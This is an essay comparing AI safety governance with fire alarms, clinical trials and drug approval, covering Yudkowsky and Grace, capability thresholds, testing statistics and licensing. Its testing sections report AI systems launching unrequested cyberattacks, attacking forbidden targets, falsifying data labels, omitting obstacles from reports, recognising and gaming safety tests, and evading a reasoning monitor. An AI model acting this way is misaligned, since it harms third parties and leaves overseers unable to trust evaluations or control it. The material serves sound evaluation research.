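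People have sometimes failed to predict breakthroughs that they were about to make themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Outsiders had little chance of doing better, and some eminent people were still calling flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown.

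Yudkowsky chose these examples from forecasts that failed, so they don't show that something forecast to be fifty years away is usually two years away. He admits that people also made such forecasts about things that really were decades away. He argues that the forecaster is in the same state of mind either way, because he doesn't see how the thing could be done. This seems right, but it counts equally against anyone who is confident that AGI is near.

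He then gives reasons why most experts would miss the approach of AGI:

- The timing depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most researchers aren't on that team. While Fermi's reactor was running in a Chicago squash court, a physicist elsewhere might still have thought it was fifty years off.
- Researchers judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools. In 2017, by Yudkowsky's estimate, one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years before.
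- Many forecasts have no worked-out reasoning behind them. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing that they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

He supports the last point with a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they said in 121 years. Others were asked about every *task* and said 44 years. However, the first group had already given dates for a series of single occupations, each harder to automate than the last, which may have led them to give a later final date.

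The most important step in Yudkowsky's argument is that people can respond to any result short of AGI by saying the task was easier than they had thought. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned that computers had improved, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had expected. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go in 2016, as a sign that fairly general methods were working, but he could see that others would say Go had been an easy target too. On his account, there will be warning signs before AGI, but people will always be able to dispute whether they are warning signs.

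To help readers examine their own reluctance, he asks them to imagine that they believe AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else on Earth believes it too and agrees on what to do. If acting feels much easier in that situation, the date was not the real reason for their hesitation.

### Grace's reply

In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts tentatively concedes that people are less cautious when they fear looking frightened. She has no firm opinion on whether AGI will have the kind of alarm Yudkowsky describes, but she disputes that people usually escape dangers, even fires, because of such an alarm.

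One of her examples is a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm was also ringing, and participants sitting with calm actors stayed in the room anyway. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do, and leave promptly when a person in a vest tells them to. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert says that diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

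These are films and anecdotes, and the rerun was never written up, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarms fail. They do show that a siren doesn't reliably make it acceptable to leave. Common knowledge is also fragile, because if people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be certain that the others are taking it seriously.

Grace thinks alarms work in several other ways. They wake people up, and they give a nervous person more to cite than a smell of smoke. In a school or dormitory, people leave because they'll get into trouble if they don't, and the noise is unpleasant enough to drive out even those who aren't afraid of fire. The dean who wrote the evacuation rule did so on an ordinary day, when nobody could have accused him of panicking.

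She describes how concern builds gradually when there is no alarm. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step, the others' reactions either make it easier to show more concern or end the matter. The first person to walk out risks looking foolish, but makes leaving less embarrassing for the next.

She finds the same pattern in larger risks, where people acted without waiting for everyone to agree. Several countries banned CFCs after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976 that these gases damage the ozone layer. A smaller group of scientists had presumably been worried and investigating before then. Restraint in early genetic engineering also began with a few worried researchers, and some of their colleagues opposed it to the end.

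Grace also doubts that fear is the main thing people hide. Wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation in front of the class is just as hard, though neither shows fear. Perhaps getting up to leave amounts to asking the others to follow, and it would be painful if nobody did. If so, saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out should help, whereas it would make things worse if the problem were shame about fear. She guesses that it helps.

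In practice, Yudkowsky and Katja Grace disagree about what to do without an alarm. Yudkowsky wants people to act now because he thinks they will never feel more certain than they do today. Grace thinks the evidence will keep changing until AGI arrives, so people should keep following it and correct for a likely bias towards doing nothing. Evidence that anyone can cite helps, such as a survey she helped to run, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%.

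Grace has the better account of how groups come to act, but it doesn't show that they act in time. In a footnote she says she suspects the coordinated response to AI will come too late, which is very close to Yudkowsky's worry. Governments could respond slowly to ozone depletion because the layer could recover once they banned the gases damaging it, but a response that came after an irreversible failure would be too late.

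### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, quotes his two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident.

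Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that leading companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Several of his competitors agreed. According to an Associated Press summary carried by Boston 25 News, OpenAI's Sam Altman supported pacing and committed his company to accepting outside evaluators. He added that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be. Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI for years, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving control to a handful of companies.

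Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He argued that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that liability gives it another reason to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. According to The Irish Times, President Donald Trump was indifferent to the risks and stressed competition with China.

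Some of this goes against Yudkowsky's forecast. He thought there would never be a time before AGI when people could call it imminent and act without fear of looking foolish. But the heads of competing companies publicly asked for a slowdown, and their rivals responded by arguing about who should be responsible. He also expected any general panic to start from something like a Hollywood film, whereas Amodei's example was an actual attack.

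But the forecast that people would keep disagreeing whatever signs appeared has held up. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined that, shortly before the end, sceptics would point out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots have now held sensible conversations for years, and people still disagree about what that means.

The sequence looks more like Grace's escalation. Musk had accepted the embarrassment early, Amodei came forward with a detailed plan, and others joined him within days. Grace had also foreseen that such a process gets stuck because many levels of caution are possible for any danger, so even people who agree that something is wrong will disagree about what to do. In a building, somebody in authority settles the question by ordering everyone out. The obvious authority over American AI companies is the federal government, but its head saw no reason to slow down.

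So embarrassment was probably not the main obstacle by then. Zuckerberg and Huang said openly that each company could look after itself, rather than waiting quietly for someone else to act first. Common knowledge would do little to change their minds and wouldn't remove competitive pressure. Huang's confidence in the market is also hard to justify for safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

Another weakness of an alarm raised by executives is that they might profit from it. An Irish Times column lists suspicions that they may want relief from a very expensive race, a cosy cartel with regulators on its side, or a way to head off stricter rules. The column calls these suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, pointing out that governments rightly regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy. Even so, outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive's warning is sincere or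 self-serving, a problem they don't have with a smoke detector.

The public may also have noticed less than specialists did. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI progress to a race car seen from the trackside. The car is a blur at either 150 or 400 miles an hour, although 400 would be extraordinary. Similarly, close observers of AI see large advances from month to month, while people who glance at the headlines see steady progress.

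The Irish Times column said on 21 September that little would probably be done for now, and that a survivable disaster might be what finally brought in strict rules. An alarm is meant to spare people from having to learn from an accident in this way.

### Thresholds agreed beforehand

Grace points out that people built fire alarms and decided in advance what everyone should do when one goes off. She advises anyone who thinks alarms are important to do the same for AI, by choosing measurable benchmarks before the social pressure begins and getting authorities to agree on what each one would mean and which precautions should follow.

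AI companies attempt something like this in their safety frameworks by setting *capability thresholds*. Each threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability and the measures the company will take if a model has it. The company runs evaluations during development to check for the ability. The evaluations correspond to the smoke detector, and the required measures to the evacuation plan. In principle, nobody then has to be the first to say that it is time to act.

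The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model is at the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at the Critical level if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do harm before any customer has access to it.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers was to get the full abilities.

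OpenAI's decision to act before it was sure fits the reasoning about false alarms. If stricter controls are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, a fairly low probability of that harm is enough to justify them. The plan also worked, in that the company announced the crossing and took the kind of measures it had promised. The framework required adequate safeguards at the "Critical" level but not a halt, though the model's sale within the week would have surprised anyone who had assumed that "Critical" meant "stop."

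A threshold differs most from a siren in what people have to do next. People who hear a siren leave and can ask questions outside, but a company that crosses a threshold has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It makes that judgement about its own product while its competitors are catching up, so the pressure that the threshold was supposed to remove affects this decision instead.

A threshold also covers only the hazards that someone thought to specify. A smoke detector doesn't detect carbon monoxide, and a test of how well a model can break into computers doesn't measure whether it will do so without being asked.

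One company's threshold also does not create common knowledge across the industry. Each developer writes its own, and a rival has no duty to respond when OpenAI crosses one. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for common testing requirements and shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself without human help. These would be closer to a single fire alarm for the whole industry, if the companies also agreed on how to respond to it.

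Grace had suggested that AI companies should have something like a fire warden, who watches over the safety of different projects and has the authority to pause one. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would fill part of this role. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. The plan, as The Irish Times quotes it, doesn't give them the power to stop a project.

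## Clinical trials and the testing of AI systems

A capability threshold is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, since a company that tests badly won't know it has crossed one. Crawford's third example, the drug trial, is a method for testing well. A drug company has to find out what a promising chemical will do in millions of people without injuring many volunteers. AI companies have copied the early steps of this method more closely than the later ones. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which is a problem drug companies don't have.

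### How a drug trial works

Researchers first study a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, which keeps the plainly poisonous ones away from people. Before the first human dose, an American company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, its manufacturing information and a *protocol*, the written plan of the trial. The agency has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would run an unreasonable risk, though it rarely does. The FDA's *Step 3*, an official guide, divides the research in people into phases:

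| Phase | People | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, rarer or slower side effects | 25% to 30% |
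| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Harms that the earlier phases missed | |

Multiplying these shares shows that only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. AbbVie, a drug company, gives a higher success rate for phase 3, and its figures imply that about 10% reach the market. By either estimate, at least nine in ten drugs that do well enough in animals to be tried in people go on to fail.

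The small early phases limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, but they can't show whether a drug works. Phase 3 has to show that, and its design matters as much as its size. Many patients get better or worse on their own. Researchers therefore need a *control group*, which receives a dummy pill (a placebo) or an existing treatment, as a Florida Department of Health factsheet explains.

If doctors chose who got a new drug, they might give it to the stronger patients, and the drug would look better than it is. Seat belt researchers had a similar problem, because careful drivers were more likely to wear belts. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers often also keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the real drug, a practice called *blinding*, because hope can affect what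 patients report and what doctors notice.

Finally, researchers fix the *endpoint*, the outcome that will count as success, before they see any results. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and choose among them afterwards, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks good (1 − 0.95²⁰). The FDA also expects adequate data from two large controlled trials. A useless drug with a 5% chance of passing each trial has a 0.25% chance of passing both.

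### What AI companies do at each stage

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, compares the steps of drug development with those of AI development. It finds plenty of overlap in the early laboratory stage, which for AI includes tests for dangerous abilities, the counterpart of toxicology, and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. It finds no AI equivalent of phases 1 to 3, the controlled trials in real conditions. A public beta version comes closest to phase 4, so on this account AI companies go straight from laboratory tests to public release.

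OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing that the company published with the model, describes something like the phases of a clinical trial. Astra-based models had to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before anyone at OpenAI could use them. After a period of restricted internal use, more employees got them as coding agents. After the release in September 2026, OpenAI monitored all use in which the model operated tools and kept access to its cybersecurity abilities restricted.

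OpenAI also used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a kind of control group. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had both Astra and Sol write the next turn. Another AI system simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor then graded each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 covers acts a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, compared with 73 times for Sol.

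In one respect, this comparison is better than a drug trial, because both models got the same tasks, while no patient can both take a drug and not take it. But the comparison only shows which model behaves better. In another of OpenAI's tests, Sol without its usual safeguards attacked forbidden targets in 55.4% of unusually hard cases, so doing better than Sol isn't a demanding standard.

Fixed endpoints are rarer. According to the physician's essay, AI companies assess risk mostly by qualitative judgement, without testing a hypothesis stated in advance. One example is a biology exercise that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos 5.2, whose results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished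 in the allotted 16 hours without it. These figures are guesses about how a control group would have performed. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what number would have changed the decision.

A staged release could supply both missing parts, random assignment and a stopping rule. A company with more customers waiting for a new model than it wants to serve at first could choose the first group at random, leave the rest on the old model, and announce beforehand that it will stop if serious flags exceed a certain rate. If the true rates matched those in OpenAI's simulation, 0.063% and 0.135%, about 40,000 independent tasks in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI simulated more tasks than that. This is harder in practice because companies like to choose their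 first customers, and because waiting delays the benefits for other customers, as it does with useful drugs. A staged release without random assignment and a stopping rule still limits how many people a bad model reaches, but it is weak evidence about whether the model is safe for everyone else.

### A randomized trial of AI help in the laboratory

The clinical trial method applies most directly to tests of what people can do with a model. One worry is that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests don't measure what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

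Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to work with the internet but with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would have got from them.

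The study's main endpoint, registered beforehand, was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, the data are compatible with a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with it. A tenfold increase is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is quite possible.

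The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and her co-authors had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

Other results favour the models slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Taken together, the results probably reflect a modest benefit. The trial also shows why researchers need to choose the endpoint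 before they see the results. Otherwise, people can use accurate figures from the cell culture task to raise alarm about AI, or from the core tasks to argue that the alarm is overdone.

The gap between written tests and bench work is a more robust finding. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so people with more practice using the models might have benefited more from them.

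Hong and her co-authors warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because the technology changes quickly. Six weeks into the trial, participants in the AI group got access to GPT-5, and eleven days later to Claude Opus 4.1. A drug company that replaced its pill mid-trial would have to start again. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

### How much a clean record proves

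Safety testers often want to rule out something that has never happened in their tests. Suppose the true chance of failure is p on each run. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So

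p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has been harmed. It quotes the Canadian statistician Hanley, who asked in a 1983 article whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. After 30 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be 10%.

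The rule explains why drug companies keep monitoring a drug for side effects after it is approved. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 people and no cases of liver failure can only show that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean a thousand cases among a million patients. A tester would need about three million runs without a failure to show that the failure is rarer than one in a million.

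3/n is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that it is deliberately pessimistic and that combining the limits for several risks compounds the pessimism.

AI companies can run far more tests than drug companies, because testing software costs less than testing drugs on patients. In OpenAI's simulation with 54,218 tasks, neither model received a level 4 flag (misbehaviour as part of a wider plan). By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such misbehaviour on similar tasks is below about 1 in 18,000. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still misbehave this way up to about 55 times a day.

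Risk is harder to measure when it comes from people misusing a model. The physician's essay calculates that showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model would take about 3,000 attempts by separate teams. If each team had a million dollars, the test would cost $3 billion, roughly a hundred times as much as a phase 3 trial. The essay says that companies typically used teams of three to ten experts instead. If ten independent teams fail, the rule only limits the success rate to below about 30% (the exact limit is 26%).

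### When the runs aren't independent or the product changes

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent tests and a constant probability of failure. Both are reasonable assumptions when 3,000 patients with different bodies take the same pill.

Runs of an AI model can be much more alike than patients in a trial. If testers run each of 100 scenarios 200 times, and the model either always fails or never fails in a given scenario, 20,000 runs without a failure provide only as much information as 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, not 0.015%. Real models are less predictable than that, but repeating a scenario still adds less information than trying a new one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. It falsified none in 20,000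 further runs with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. This is reassuring about that task with that explanation, but it is little evidence of how Astra behaves with other tasks or prompts.

Two cybersecurity tests illustrate the same point more clearly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model very hard hacking problems and plants a tempting target outside the permitted area. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that the model attacked the planted target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote its own simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. More clean runs of OpenAI's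 test wouldn't have predicted the 12% rate. OpenAI does say in the system card that the 0% result doesn't show the model would respect every boundary.

Changing a product also changes its probability of failure. Companies can't alter an approved drug without new studies to show that the old evidence still applies. AI companies release new versions every few months, and some are worse than their predecessors in some respects. OpenAI's next major version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and that its resistance to users' attempts to trick it had slipped during development, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses. Three million runs of the September model without a failure would not have guaranteed the same result from the November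 model.

OpenAI warns that its simulation is only a rough guide to behaviour outside the company, because customers make different requests than its own engineers do. Doctors have a similar problem when they prescribe a drug to people unlike those in the trial. But some AI users search for the one request that would turn a system into a weapon, which patients don't do with their medicines. The physician's essay raises this as a general objection to the comparison, since drug trials look for harm to the person who takes the drug and have no procedure for someone who intends to use it against others.

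### Models that recognise a test

A statistician would be familiar with all of these problems, but less so with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests don't measure its behaviour in use, and running more of them doesn't fix this. The third of the four conditions, that the thing tested is the thing used, then fails even though the software is identical.

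Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use by showing it records of conversations and asking which came from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Small differences between models mean little, because the choice of questions alone could move the score by up to 0.08. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, and it measures what they can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

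Testers look for unprompted awareness of a test in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Apollo found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7% at the lower of those settings. Given these rates and a testing period of only three days, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. This method also misses some cases. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

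Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, the company's investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (June 2026) reported that evaluation awareness had also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

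A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so the effect on behaviour matters more than these percentages. Cheema's complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates that effect. Other evidence on it is mixed:

- Anthropic suppressed the signs of test awareness inside an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, and other results barely changed.
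- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after one added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The author calls this work of a couple of days very tentative.
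- OpenAI researchers compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings with similar cases from real use. As Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports, the models behaved *worse* in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, and in 5% to 23% of real ones.

The OpenAI study suggests why the effect can go in either direction. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they thought the warning was a trick. AISI had a related doubt about its own result, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the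 60 attacks are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. So researchers can't correct for awareness by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

Clinical trials have long blinded patients and doctors because they, unlike the pill, can recognise a trial. The equivalent for AI is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI's simulation, which starts from real tasks, goes some way towards this. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Astra's advantage over Sol remained when tasks in which either model showed such awareness were left out. However, later models may recognise a simulation that earlier ones didn't, whereas a placebo keeps working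 year after year.

Monitoring after release avoids much of the difficulty, because real use isn't a test. AI safety therefore depends more on this monitoring than drug safety depends on phase 4, since the earlier phases of drug testing are more reliable. However, OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and the company reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can sometimes evade it when told to try. In November, OpenAI said that Astra was better at evading the monitor than its predecessor in some tests.

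## Drug approval and the licensing of AI models

A drug company pays for a large trial because the FDA will otherwise keep its drug off the market. Political scientists call this *approval regulation*, in which a company may sell a product only after it has carried out required tests and the government has allowed the sale. No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to get such approval. But in the summer of 2026 the American government decided when two of them could offer their newest models to the public, and the dispute that followed is a fairly good test of what AI policy can take from drug approval.

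### How the FDA got the power to refuse

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, but a company could sell a new one without approval. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test, so federal inspectors had to seize the bottles for a labelling offence. The company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

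Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that many women took for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects, often of the limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the American application in 1960, kept asking for better safety data and had not approved the drug when reports of the defects arrived from Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval.

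A disaster can get a law passed without determining what is in it. The 1962 drug law, for example, doesn't match the thalidomide disaster very well. The problem with thalidomide was safety, and the 1938 law had largely kept it out of American pharmacies. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on overpriced and useless drugs for years, and the disaster gave him the votes to pass the 1962 law.

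Together the two laws reversed the burden of proof. In 1906 the government had to show that something was wrong with a medicine, but since 1962 the maker has had to show that a drug is safe and effective before it can be sold.

This also changes whether a company benefits from testing its drug. Suppose a drug would bring in $500 million, and a proper trial costs $50 million and has a 60% chance of showing that the drug is useless. If patients can't tell a good drug from a bad one, the company earns $500 million by selling it untested, but only $150 million on average by testing it first (0.4 × 500 − 50). If a regulator refuses all untested drugs, the company earns nothing without a trial and still earns $150 million on average with one.

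Before 1962, the FDA cleared drugs for sale on safety alone. When it later had outside experts review about 3,400 of these products, they found that roughly 1,000 did not work for their stated use.

### What the FDA forces into the open

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this production of knowledge as the main lesson for AI policy from drug regulation. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI systems are similarly opaque, and their makers have similar reasons to leave them that way.

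Drug companies have to give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency rewrites for the public. The agency also keeps databases of trials and of harms reported after approval. With this information, doctors can refuse to prescribe a drug that the agency approved too easily, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. In AI, few outsiders have both the information and the power to reject a model in this way.

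The institute also thinks AI policy has focused on harm and taken the benefits for granted. Regulators can't weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has measured, which is why the FDA assesses safety and effectiveness together.

The FDA gets all this from companies because it controls entry to the market. A large technology company can budget for a fine, but not for being unable to sell its product. The agency's power drops once a drug is on sale. AI Now lists other faults, including the fees companies pay towards the review of their own drugs and the expense of approval, which protects large firms from small ones. It takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency.

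AI Now suggests that approval could work for an AI product with one purpose, such as reading X-rays, because a regulator could test it. The FDA already approves medical devices that use AI. A general-purpose model is much harder to test because nobody can list in advance all the harms it might cause. For such models, AI Now suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

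### Carpenter and Ezell on where the model breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) examine that difficulty in much more detail. They ask what has to be true of an industry before approval can work there. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

By their definition, approval regulation must include both required tests and a power to refuse approval based on the results. A regulator that can refuse approval has the leverage to say how companies must test, and good tests give it grounds for its decision. It usually demands more evidence than companies would gather on their own, so they test more. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well for years, because most of their profit comes from their newest products, and the regulator will judge the next one too.

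A drug is the same molecule in the pharmacy as it was in the trial. Developers and customers can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new software tools, and either may change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to say which changes make it a new product. Learning from experience would also be harder, since reports from thousands of patients can be combined only if they all took the same drug. An AI regulator might also have to approve the training of a model as well as its sale, because someone can steal an unreleased model, while a failed drug does no harm if nobody takes it. The Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing, has since strengthened this argument.

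Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver and how to measure the damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. With AI, regulators may be able to name a harm without being able to give it a probability, a situation the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. They may also fail to think of the harm at all. Before 2008, for example, banks and their supervisors ran stress tests that didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers who deliberately try to make an AI model misbehave are also limited to what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that regulators should act on the worst harm anyone can imagine, since someone can always imagine the end of the world.

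A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a dangerous AI model can harm people anywhere, and it may come from a country with looser rules. National approval therefore protects a country less from AI than from drugs, and common international standards matter more. The history of drug regulation gives some hope for such standards, because European rules were once laxer than American ones and Europe moved towards the stricter standard.

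Approval also needs inspectors. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish studies they promised to do after approval. Of 85 commitments for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 five years later. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has nothing comparable. As long as training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, a company would struggle to hide it, because whoever supplies the computing power can see the demand. Hiding it gets easier as training becomes cheaper.

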